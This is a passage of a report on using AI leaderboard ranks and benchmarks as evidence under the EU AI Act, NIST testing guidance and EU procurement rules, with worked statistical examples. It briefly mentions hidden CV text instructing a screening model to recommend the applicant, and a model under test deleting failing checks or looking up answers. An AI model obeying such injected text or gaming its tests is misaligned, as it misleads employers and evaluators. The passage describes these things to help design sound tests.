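| Unqualified applicants of 50 or over whom the tool recommends | 10 of 200 (5%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Right overall | 91.3% | 90.9% |

With the first-placed model, the tool makes 174 mistakes in 2,000 decisions and easily meets the threshold for overall accuracy. But it rejects qualified older applicants six times as often as younger ones, perhaps because it treats long careers or old qualifications as a poor match. The margin of error on the 30% is

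1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/200) ≈ 0.064,

so the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%, far above the limit of 15%. With the ninth-placed model, the rate for older applicants is 10%, give or take about 4 points, and the tool passes. The small difference in overall accuracy between the two models could be chance.

Reporting accuracy separately for each age group would help less than one might expect. In the test, half the applicants are qualified, but suppose that only 10% are in real use. With the first-placed model, the tool would then be right about

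0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 92% = 92.3%

of younger applicants and

0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 95% = 92.5%

of older ones. It would look marginally *better* for older applicants while still rejecting 30% of those who are qualified, because most decisions would concern unqualified people. The company was right to include extra qualified applicants in its test, since it needs them to measure wrongful rejections. It should record that choice and adjust the overall accuracy before telling customers what to expect.

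The company could keep the first-placed model, change the instructions or the cut-off, and try again. It would need new applications for the final test, because it would have used the first 2,000 to adjust the tool. Measuring a 30% rejection rate to within 3 percentage points would take about 900 qualified older applicants.

### Accuracy, robustness and signed reports

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the system must maintain its accuracy throughout its life, and its accuracy levels and relevant metrics "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use". Article 13 adds that the instructions must, when appropriate, describe performance for particular groups. An honest declaration for the first version of this tool would include the 30%. A customer who reads the advertising line "Built on the world's top-ranked model" as a statement of the tool's accuracy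 has been misled.

To test robustness, the company could submit the same CV as a two-column PDF, with typing errors, or in another language, and count how often the recommendation changes. Applicants may also hide white text in a CV telling the model to recommend them. Article 15 covers this trick by requiring resilience "against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". COMPL-AI's hijacking tests could identify a weak model, but they don't show whether the tool removes hidden text before the model reads it. If the tool keeps learning from recruiters' choices, the company must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased recommendations become training data.

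Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, contains yes-or-no questions about whether the provider has documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed robustness reports. The checklist is useful for finding gaps in a file, but a provider could answer yes to every question even if its tool rejects 30% of qualified older applicants.

Annex IV requires the file to describe the test data, procedures and metrics, including metrics for potentially discriminatory effects. It also requires test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. A screenshot of a leaderboard has at most a date. The leaderboard's operator didn't test the tool and has no reason to sign for it. An employee who signed instead would be vouching for a test they neither ran nor saw.

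Article 25 requires the company and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply, and the Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The company should use the agreement to get the exact version number and advance notice of updates, because an unannounced update could make its test results obsolete. The rule exempts people who publish tools under a free, open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Volunteers who publish a benchmark this way therefore owe the company no such help, even if a benchmark counts as a tool "used" in the system.

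### Who checks the file

Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring system does its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside the company has to check the file before this tool goes on sale. The provider checks its quality management system and confirms that the documentation shows compliance and that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

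| Type of high-risk system | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education and most other uses in Annex III | By the provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | By the provider if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements; otherwise by a designated body |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | By the procedure in the product's own law. Where that law lets manufacturers who follow standards avoid an outside assessment, the standards or specifications they follow must also cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems |

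A national authority can ask for the file later. If the model's developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool instead. Self-assessment makes a leaderboard more tempting because the rank may be the only outside evidence in the file, but the rank is a measure of the model, not the hiring tool. The company would gain more from paying an independent statistician to repeat the test on the 2,000 applications.

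### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Following a harmonised standard would put the company in a stronger position. CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, draft these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each one and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A system that follows the standard is then presumed to conform to the law's requirements, but only those that the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them has to prove compliance in some other way.

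If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications", which create the same presumption. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The EU cited delays to both the standards and these specifications when it adopted the Omnibus.

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to adopt the standards, and the deadline was then extended to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Only one standard is known to have completed the whole process.

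| Standard | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal; applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to national bodies for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft open for comment from 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft open for comment from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

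The dates for the finished standard come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The drafts' dates come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and two iTeh Standards sales pages, *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The accuracy project's start date comes from *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards body.

The company can already use EN 18286 to organise its testing, record-keeping and responsibilities. According to Estonia's standards body, EVS, the standard mainly helps with Article 17, on quality management. Following it can't make up for a failed accuracy test. The European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, so lawyers may disagree about the legal effect of a standard for Article 17.

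The accuracy standard matters most to the hiring file, but it may not take effect before the hiring rules do. EN 18286 took 94 days to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the accuracy standard by the end of August 2027 for it to apply in time.

None of the published descriptions of these standards names a public benchmark. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as a sector-neutral document covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. Such a document might explain how to choose a metric or report a margin of error, but it is unlikely to specify which questions a hiring company should test its model on.

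Article 15(2) addresses this gap by requiring the Commission to work with "metrology and benchmarking authorities", among others, to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". The duty is weak because many actions could count as encouragement. The Commission has asked for standards on accuracy and robustness, and its Joint Research Centre published the studies of benchmarks for general-purpose models. But the Commission does not appear to have endorsed a benchmark for hiring or any other high-risk use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) provides a legal and technical analysis intended partly to inform the benchmarks that Article 15(2) envisages.

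### How a community benchmark could get in

Suppose academics publish a good benchmark for CV screening, with realistic applications and error rates for different groups. The benchmark could gain official standing in several ways.

CEN and CENELEC could adopt the benchmark into a standard. Outsiders can take part in the drafting, and StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* invites experts on both subjects to join the relevant working groups. But the academics would have to freeze a version, and could no longer replace questions that developers had trained on. It would probably work better if the standard set out what any acceptable test must do and the academics showed that their benchmark does it.

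Adoption would also make the process less open. Anyone can read a typical community benchmark for free, whereas iTeh Standards sells the drafts. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the AI standards are made. An earlier Ombudsman document shows that the complainant had questioned the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee.

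An accredited laboratory could run the benchmark. National accreditation bodies check whether testing laboratories meet the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which requires a laboratory to be impartial and competent, validate its methods, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, handle complaints and issue traceable reports. Accreditation covers only the methods listed in the laboratory's scope, so a laboratory accredited to test electrical equipment can't use that status for CV screening. Unlike the leaderboard, the laboratory would give the company a report on its own tool and take responsibility for the result.

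Accreditation still wouldn't show that the test was the right one, since a laboratory can precisely measure performance on irrelevant questions. Article 4a's ban on access by "other parties" could also prevent an outside laboratory from using data on applicants' ethnicity or health. The Act doesn't require the company to use an accredited laboratory, and a small firm may find the cost hard to justify.

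A regulatory sandbox may be the most realistic route for a new benchmark. In a sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system under supervision for a limited time before selling it, following a plan agreed with the authority. The Omnibus requires every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027, only four months before the hiring rules apply. The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox, but only for systems it supervises, which would exclude this company's tool.

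Participation in a sandbox is voluntary, and the core activities are free for start-ups and other small companies, according to *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026). At the end, the authority writes an exit report. The report is not a certificate, but under Article 57 regulators must take it positively into account. Some sandboxes offer only legal advice, while others include technical tests. A benchmark could be one of those tests if the authority agreed that it suited the tool.

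Buscemi and colleagues in Luxembourg have built free software for this kind of testing. It combines results from different tests in a common format, keeps a log that reveals tampering, and lets outsiders add tests as plug-ins. They compare it with COMPL-AI, whose fixed set of tests for language models can't be adapted to every tool and sector. A pilot in a real sandbox contributed to an official exit report, which is better evidence than a demonstration. But the researchers were also the pilot's technical testers, and they report that it left several features untested, including the plug-in system that a community benchmark would depend on.

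The leaderboard rank is therefore screening evidence, which gives the hiring company a reason to include a model in its own tests. It is too remote from the tool to support a claim about the tool's accuracy or fairness. A community benchmark built for CV screening could provide supporting evidence if the company or a laboratory ran it on the finished tool. It could also provide comparative evidence for choosing between two models if the company tested both inside the tool and reported errors for each group. Neither the rank nor the benchmark would be conclusive evidence, even if it were adopted into a harmonised standard.

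## NIST guidance: what makes a benchmark result usable

European rules set out what a provider has to prove, while NIST gives more detailed advice on how to run a benchmark and how far to trust the result. NIST released or drafted four documents on testing AI between January and November 2026. None is binding, but companies in any country can use them, and US states can reward companies for following an older NIST framework.

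### A framework without a pass mark

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, has four functions: Govern (who is responsible), Map (what the system is for and what could go wrong), Measure, and Manage (what to do about the risks). Under Measure, an organisation chooses suitable metrics, tests the system for qualities such as reliability, safety and fairness, tracks risks over time, and checks whether its measurements are useful. NIST advises testing under conditions similar to real use and recording where the results stop applying. It also recommends that people who didn't build the system help assess it. A leaderboard's operator is independent in that sense, but has usually never seen the organisation's system.

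The framework has no pass mark because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A hospital and a games studio can both follow it while accepting very different error rates. A benchmark score of 85% therefore neither meets nor fails the framework until the organisation has set and explained a limit, much as the hiring company had to do under Article 9.

State law can still make the framework worth following. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law contained a similar defence for companies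 that found and fixed a violation. Colorado later postponed the law to June 2026 and reopened debate over its contents, so a company should check the current text before relying on that defence.

The Texas defence depends on a company having followed a process, and a high leaderboard rank is not evidence that it did. The Profile advises against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. A company that wants this protection would do better to keep dated records of its own tests, the problems it found and what it did about them. Those tests can include a public benchmark.

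### Nine practices for running a benchmark

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the first draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to benchmark testing, on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide as voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI, though NIST also wants good evaluations to inform purchasing. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, so a compliance file should cite the guide as a draft.

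NIST's draft guidance covers tests that software marks without a person judging each answer. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST considers these tests best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They are less effective when quality is subjective, conditions keep changing or people work alongside the model.

Two later documents extend this advice. In July 2026, *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, added guidance for outside evaluators. The network consists of the EU and nine countries, including the US, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the document the network's first of this kind. *Best Practice* recommends automated tests particularly "as a baseline or screening tool"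 alongside periodic human review. In August, NIST published a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessment from several "Events", as in a decathlon. Corporate Compliance Insights highlights NIST's warning that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target, and advises companies not to aim at having "passed TEVV".

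To see what the nine practices in AI 800-2 involve, suppose a company wants a language model to run a customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds.

The first two practices concern the choice of test. The company writes down why it is testing and what ability it wants to measure, in this case handling refund requests correctly under its own rules. It then records whether each candidate benchmark measures that ability directly or only something related. A benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations measures it fairly directly, while a set of mathematics problems is a poor substitute, even if it is widely cited.

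The next four cover designing the test procedure, writing the code, running it and looking for faults. The company must mark every model's answers in the same way, but it may adapt its instructions to each model if it wants to know the best that each can do. The International Network warns that evaluators often make the mistake of tuning their instructions on the questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping the other 20–30% for the final run.

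Faults in a benchmark run can easily go unnoticed. A model with internet access may look up the answers, and one with access to the test files may delete the checks it is failing. Two hosting companies may get different results from the same model, for example because one stores its parameters less precisely to save money. The company should therefore keep the full logs and record the model version, the host and all the settings. Readers can't check for these problems if a leaderboard lists only a model's name and score.

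The last three practices are about reporting. The company estimates the uncertainty in its results, shares enough detail for others to check them, and limits its claims to what it tested.

### What commenters wanted to add

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST should pay more attention to reliability. It reports on over 500 benchmark runs that tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. Agents frequently completed a task on one run and failed it on another under identical conditions. They often handled technical faults such as timeouts, but a harmless rewording of the instructions could make them fail. Most could not predict which tasks they would fail.

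An average score hides some of these differences. Suppose two refund agents each succeed 70% of the time. One always handles the same 70% of cases correctly, so the company can learn which cases to send to its staff. The other has a 70% chance of success on every case. If it attempted the same case five times, it would get all five attempts right only

0.7^5 ≈ 17%

of the time, and the company couldn't predict which cases would go wrong. A leaderboard that runs each test once would show both agents at about 70%.

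The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. Their argument is convincing for agents that act without supervision, but running each benchmark five times costs roughly five times as much, which many volunteers would struggle to afford.

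Civil rights groups pointed out that automated marking can miss failures, a problem that repeated runs can't solve. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations signed NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tested whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending homes to buyers, including "steering", which means directing people of different races to different areas. Software marked the answers, but people who checked the raw data found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the software had missed. The letter gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often automated marking misses such failures.

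The groups argue that the most important decision is what to measure, because a well-run test of the wrong thing will miss the worst harms. For areas such as housing and employment, they want tests for disparate treatment (different answers to identical requests from different groups) and disparate impact (unequal outcomes), with results for each group. They also want human review, field tests and monitoring after release. Parts of the letter ask NIST to "require" these steps, but NIST can't do that in a voluntary guide. A company can still adopt them, and should, because in the hiring example the tool with the higher overall accuracy rejected 30% of qualified older applicants.

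The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) deals most directly with compliance. This little-known group, which promotes credentials for AI agents, objects that the draft doesn't explain how to use results for certification. Certification would need pass marks, independent evaluators and a record of who handled the evidence. The group also found no advice on how often to repeat a test, a serious omission when a developer can update a model several times a year.

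### The practices as a checklist

The Princeton researchers publish their reliability results on a public dashboard, an academic example of a volunteer-maintained leaderboard. The table lists NIST's nine practices as questions, with answers based on the researchers' own description.

| NIST practice | Question to ask | Princeton's reliability dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Define the objective | What does the test measure, and why? | Met: it measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety |
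| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Do the tasks match that objective? | Partly met: customer-service tasks suit a refund agent, but there are few benchmarks |
| 2.1 Design the procedure | Are the conditions fair and realistic? | Met: five runs per task, plus reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated faults |
| 2.2 Write the code | Can a reader identify the version of the test? | Not described |
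| 2.3 Run the test and track results | Are there full logs, with model versions, hosts and settings? | Partly met: the researchers analyse full transcripts, but don't describe their records of versions and hosts |
| 2.4 Look for faults | Has anyone checked the answer key and the transcripts? | Met: the researchers found marking errors and repeated the analysis without the faulty tasks |
| 3.1 Analyse the results | How uncertain are the scores? | Partly met: repeated runs show how much each agent varies, but a few benchmarks say little about other kinds of task |
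| 3.2 Share details | Can outsiders check the results? | Partly met: scores are public, and the researchers favour releasing transcripts but don't say whether they release all of theirs |
| 3.3 Qualify the claims | Do the conclusions go beyond the test? | Met: the researchers call their findings preliminary and warn against equating accuracy with reliability |

This is a good result for an academic project, though an outside auditor might be stricter. The search for faults was especially useful because it found that some of the official answers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, were wrong. These errors could make an agent that was confident and right look overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

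The refund company can learn from the dashboard where to look for problems, because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. It can also copy the dashboard's method. But it can't use a model's position as evidence about its own agent, which has different instructions, tools and customers.

All nine practices concern test quality, so a compliance officer still has to ask who runs and funds the leaderboard.

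### These questions, or questions of this kind

How uncertain a benchmark score is depends on what the score is supposed to show. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. *Generalised accuracy* is its performance on all the similar questions the test could have included. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Generalised accuracy is uncertain for that reason and because a different selection of questions might have suited another model better.

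Suppose a leaderboard asks two models 200 questions, ten times each:

| Number of questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | Always right | Always right |
| 25 | Always right | Always wrong |
| 17 | Always wrong | Always right |
| 40 | Right half the time | Right half the time |
| 3 | Always wrong | Always wrong |

Model A scores 80% and Model B scores 76%, so A ranks higher. On these particular questions, chance affects only the 40 that the models sometimes get right. Each attempt at one of them has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and averaging ten attempts divides this by ten. With two models, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

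1.96 × √(2 × 40 × 0.25/10)/200 ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. A's lead of 4 points is real, as far as this test is concerned.

For questions of this kind in general, the leaderboard has to treat the 200 as a sample. A's lead comes from winning 25 questions outright and losing 17, and another sample could easily have reversed that. The operator subtracts B's average from A's on each question and calculates the standard deviation of these differences, which is about 0.467. The margin is now

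1.96 × 0.467/√200 ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 points. The true gap could be anywhere from about 2.5 points in B's favour to 10.5 in A's, so the data don't establish which model is better at such questions.

Asking every question 100 times would reduce the first margin to about 0.4 points and the second to only 6.3 points. To separate the models, the leaderboard needs more questions, about 525 if the pattern stays the same. Many operators will find it easier to rerun old questions than to write good new ones, but the extra runs will make their scores look more precise than they are for most practical purposes.

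Real leaderboards can have the same problem. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, compares models on GPQA-Diamond, the hard science test that Hobbhahn and colleagues used. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The operator can still correctly report which model did better on the test. A supplier who claims from that result that its model is "better at science" needs the wider margin of error for generalised accuracy, and the difference may then no longer be significant.

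Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, generalized linear mixed models, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. This method estimates the language models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages and had narrower margins of error, but it depends on more assumptions, which an evaluator should disclose and check.

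The method can also distinguish erratic performance from consistent failure on certain questions. The tested models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and logic puzzles. But they were more likely to get the same logic puzzle right on one attempt and wrong on another, while their results on the table problems varied more from one question to the next. The two refund agents differed in the same way, and an average alone doesn't show that difference.

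### NIST's own tests

In July 2026, NIST launched its own testing programme, which it describes in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests the models in a closed environment. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that names each eligible model and reports its scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos, and had results from one model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will focus at first on models that process both images and text.

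Volunteers would find it hard to get the same data as NIST, which protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category with its own handling rules. A hospital might lend NIST records that it would never give to an anonymous online group. Developers may also trust a government institute with an unreleased model more than they would trust a rival's research partner. Hidden questions alone are less unusual, since the safety benchmark AILuminate also has hidden prompts.

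AITE still lacks much of what a compliance file needs. Entry is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away, and readers can't infer anything from its absence. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which may not suit a company with a release date. NIST also says not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. The refund company has nothing to gain from the programme yet, because none of the first three tests involves customer service.

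A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the answer key, so they have to trust NIST and whoever supplied the data. Princeton's researchers could detect the errors in τ-bench because they could see the tasks.

NIST states that its reports do not mean that NIST or the US government endorses any product. A supplier may say that its model came first on a named AITE task on a certain date, but it would be false to advertise the model as "NIST-approved".

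NIST's AI centre, which had become CAISSI by October, also works on specialised tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. On 24 November, the centre invited comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using AI. Researchers measure it by comparing what people can do with a model and without it, for instance with only an internet search. An ordinary leaderboard can't make that comparison because it tests only the models.

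### Would compulsory assessment admit a ranking?

US lawmakers are considering whether to require outside testing of AI. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California wants mandatory audits by AI evaluators, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it warns that experts still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they want to know, and a legal duty to test wouldn't change that.

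California's law on the most advanced models, Senate Bill 53, relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies design their own risk management and publish evidence about it, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Under the California law, companies must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they don't have to hire any. A company could cite a public benchmark in these disclosures, but the state would still have to decide whether to believe the conclusion.

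The federal government has kept testing voluntary. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not published its new framework or the metrics. A developer outside the process therefore couldn't tell whether a public benchmark would be useful.

CDT's definition of third-party assessment covers outsiders who "assess, evaluate, audit, or verify AI models or systems", and a leaderboard's operator arguably evaluates models. However, there is no sign that any of the proposals would accept a community ranking as the assessment itself. A compulsory assessment needs an identifiable assessor who examines a particular system, meets a deadline and is responsible for the report. A university lab could do this under contract and use its own public benchmark as one of the tests. The model's rank would hardly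 matter then, because the state would be relying on the lab's report.

Under NIST's guidance, a company can use a leaderboard rank as screening evidence when choosing which models to test. The scores behind the rank can be supporting evidence if the test fits the claim and following the nine practices has produced a record that others can check. The scores can also be comparative evidence, but to claim that one model is better on questions like those in the test, the gap between the models' scores must be larger than the wider margin of error. No score is conclusive under the guidance, because the framework has no pass mark and a place on NIST's own leaderboard is not an endorsement.

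## Buying AI for government: can a tender ask for a leaderboard score?

A public body buying AI can write its own test requirements into the contract. But it has to treat competing suppliers fairly, and a supplier that loses can challenge the decision.

Suppose a city council in the EU wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about parking permits, housing and rubbish collection in the city's two languages. Nobody on its staff has tested a language model, so the draft tender contains this clause: "The model must rank in the top ten of leaderboard X." Leaderboard X is a respected, volunteer-run ranking that tests models on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, all in English.

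### The clause under EU law

Larger public contracts in the EU must follow national laws based on *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014). In September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the procurement directives with a single regulation that would apply directly in every member state (*Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*). The proposal was still before the European Parliament and the Council in late October, according to *Public Procurement Act* (2026), a statement from the free software campaign group FSFE. The directive therefore still governs the council's tender.

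Article 42 covers technical specifications, the part of a tender that describes what the buyer wants. They must set out the characteristics of the product, give suppliers equal access and avoid unjustified obstacles to competition. The buyer can describe the performance it needs, refer to technical standards, or combine the two. Article 42 lists the kinds of standard in order of preference, starting with national versions of European standards. The list does not include volunteer leaderboards, and every reference to a standard must include the words "or equivalent".

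The council's clause doesn't describe performance either, since a rank also depends on models that nobody will offer to the council.

Article 42 also normally forbids references to a specific make or source that favour certain companies. The clause names no company, but on the day the tender appears, anyone can look up the ten products that qualify. If four companies make all ten, the council has in effect limited the contest to those four and whoever resells their models. The council could argue that anyone with a good enough model can enter the top ten, but it would struggle to justify this obstacle because the leaderboard contains no questions about parking permits.

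Adding "or equivalent" would not help much. A bidder can show that its model matches a score by running the same questions on it. To prove equivalence to seventh place, the bidder would also need comparable results for every model near the top, and the ranking might change within a week.

### A rank as a label or a test report

Article 43 lets a buyer require a specific label, such as an eco-label, as proof that a product has certain "environmental, social or other characteristics". The label must meet five conditions.

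| Condition in Article 43 | Does leaderboard X meet it? |
|---|---|
| (a) Its requirements concern only criteria linked to the contract and suitable for defining the product's characteristics | No. Mathematics and programming in English have little to do with residents' questions |
| (b) Its criteria are objectively verifiable and non-discriminatory | Partly. Outsiders can verify scores on fixed questions with published answers, but a limit of ten places is hard to defend |
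| (c) An open and transparent procedure established it, in which all relevant stakeholders could take part | Probably not. Published code is not enough if consumers, manufacturers and public bodies had no chance to take part |
| (d) It is accessible to all interested parties | Doubtful. Even if the operator tests every model that anyone submits, only ten can qualify at a time |
| (e) A third party sets the requirements, and the bidder has no decisive influence over it | Probably, if a university runs the leaderboard. An anonymous group couldn't prove it |

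The clause fails because a label has to meet all five conditions. A label also confirms that a product meets fixed requirements, so any number of products can earn it. A volunteer group would come closer to issuing a label if it awarded a badge to every model above a published score instead of publishing a ranking. Even then, the council would have to accept equivalent labels, as well as other adequate proof from any bidder that could not get a label in time through no fault of its own.

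The part of Article 43 that is more useful to the council covers labels that meet conditions (b) to (e) but also include irrelevant matters. The buyer may not require such a label itself but may use the relevant parts of its detailed specifications. The council could treat benchmarks similarly, using the questions that suit its purpose and ignoring the rank.

Article 44 lets buyers require a test report or certificate from an accredited body. Leaderboard X is not accredited, so its web page does not qualify. The council cannot insist on certificates from one laboratory, because it must also accept those from equivalent bodies.

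If a bidder had no access to an accredited report, or could not get one in time, through no fault of its own, the council must instead accept other appropriate proof, such as a technical dossier from the manufacturer, if it shows that the product meets the requirement. If no accredited laboratory offers a suitable chatbot test, every bidder could use this exception. A bidder could include benchmark results in its dossier, so it is easier for a bidder to volunteer a public test result than for the council to demand one. The bidder would still have to show that the results concern the task in the tender.

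### A version that could stand

The council can avoid most of these problems by describing what the chatbot must do:

> (1) The test has 600 questions from residents, 300 in each of the city's two languages, and the chatbot must answer at least 526 correctly. (2) The council will test every bidder's chatbot in the same week, in the configuration offered and under the conditions in Annex B. (3) Before the test, each bidder must submit evidence that its chatbot is likely to pass. The council will accept results from version 2.1 of benchmark Y, a laboratory's test report or any equivalent evidence. (4) Each bidder must name the model version it used and report any change before signing the contract.

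Point 1 is a performance requirement of the kind that Article 42 allows. The odd-looking number comes from the council's wish to be reasonably confident that the chatbot is right at least 85% of the time. A result of 526 out of 600 is about 87.7%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.877 × 0.123/600) ≈ 0.026,

so the lower end of the range is just above 85%. Publishing the number of correct answers spares everyone an argument about statistics after the test.

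Because of the safety margin, a chatbot that is good enough can still fail. One that would be right 87% of the time in the long run would fail this test about two times in three, while one with a true rate of 90% would almost always pass. The council could reduce these failures by asking more questions, but people would have to mark more answers. Five bidders already produce 3,000 answers, and two people who each spend a minute on every answer would need 100 hours in total.

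The council should publish some sample questions so that bidders know the format, and keep the 600 test questions secret until the test. Annex B should contain the marking rules. The markers should not know which bidder supplied each answer, and every bidder should have access to the same council documents.

Benchmark Y appears only in point 3, as one of several ways to show that a chatbot is ready. Point 3 specifies the version, so an update during the tender would not change the requirement. The council should choose a benchmark of customer-service conversations or questions about documents, preferably in both languages. If it can't find one, it should delete the reference.

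The planned European standard on accuracy may eventually help. Under Article 42, a buyer that sets a performance requirement may not reject a product that complies with a European standard addressing the same requirement. But the bidder must still prove that compliance delivers the required performance, and complying with a general standard on how to measure accuracy probably wouldn't prove that a chatbot answers questions about the city's parking rules correctly.

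### What US agencies may ask suppliers for

US federal agencies follow memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI, and its companion, M-25-22, covers how they buy it. A later memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), has the most specific list of documents.

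M-26-04 carries out President Trump's order that language models bought by the government must be truthful and ideologically neutral. It doesn't apply to national security systems, and it is optional for models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence. Agencies must request some documents for every other language model they buy and may request more if the planned use requires it.

| What the agency requests | When | Place for a benchmark result |
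|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | None |
| Model, system or data card (the developer's summary of the product) | Always | Often contains the developer's benchmark scores |
| Guides and other help for users | Always | None |
| A way for users to report bad outputs | Always | None |
| Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests | If needed | The vendor's own tests, such as matched pairs of political questions |
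| Benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy | If needed | A public benchmark would fit if the vendor ran it |
| Tools for comparing models or their outputs | If needed | The agency could run its own comparison |

The memorandum does not name a leaderboard, benchmark or outside evaluator. Vendors supply nearly all the evidence, and Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for allowing them to evaluate themselves. This criticism is fair, and it is probably the best argument for letting agencies look at outside rankings.

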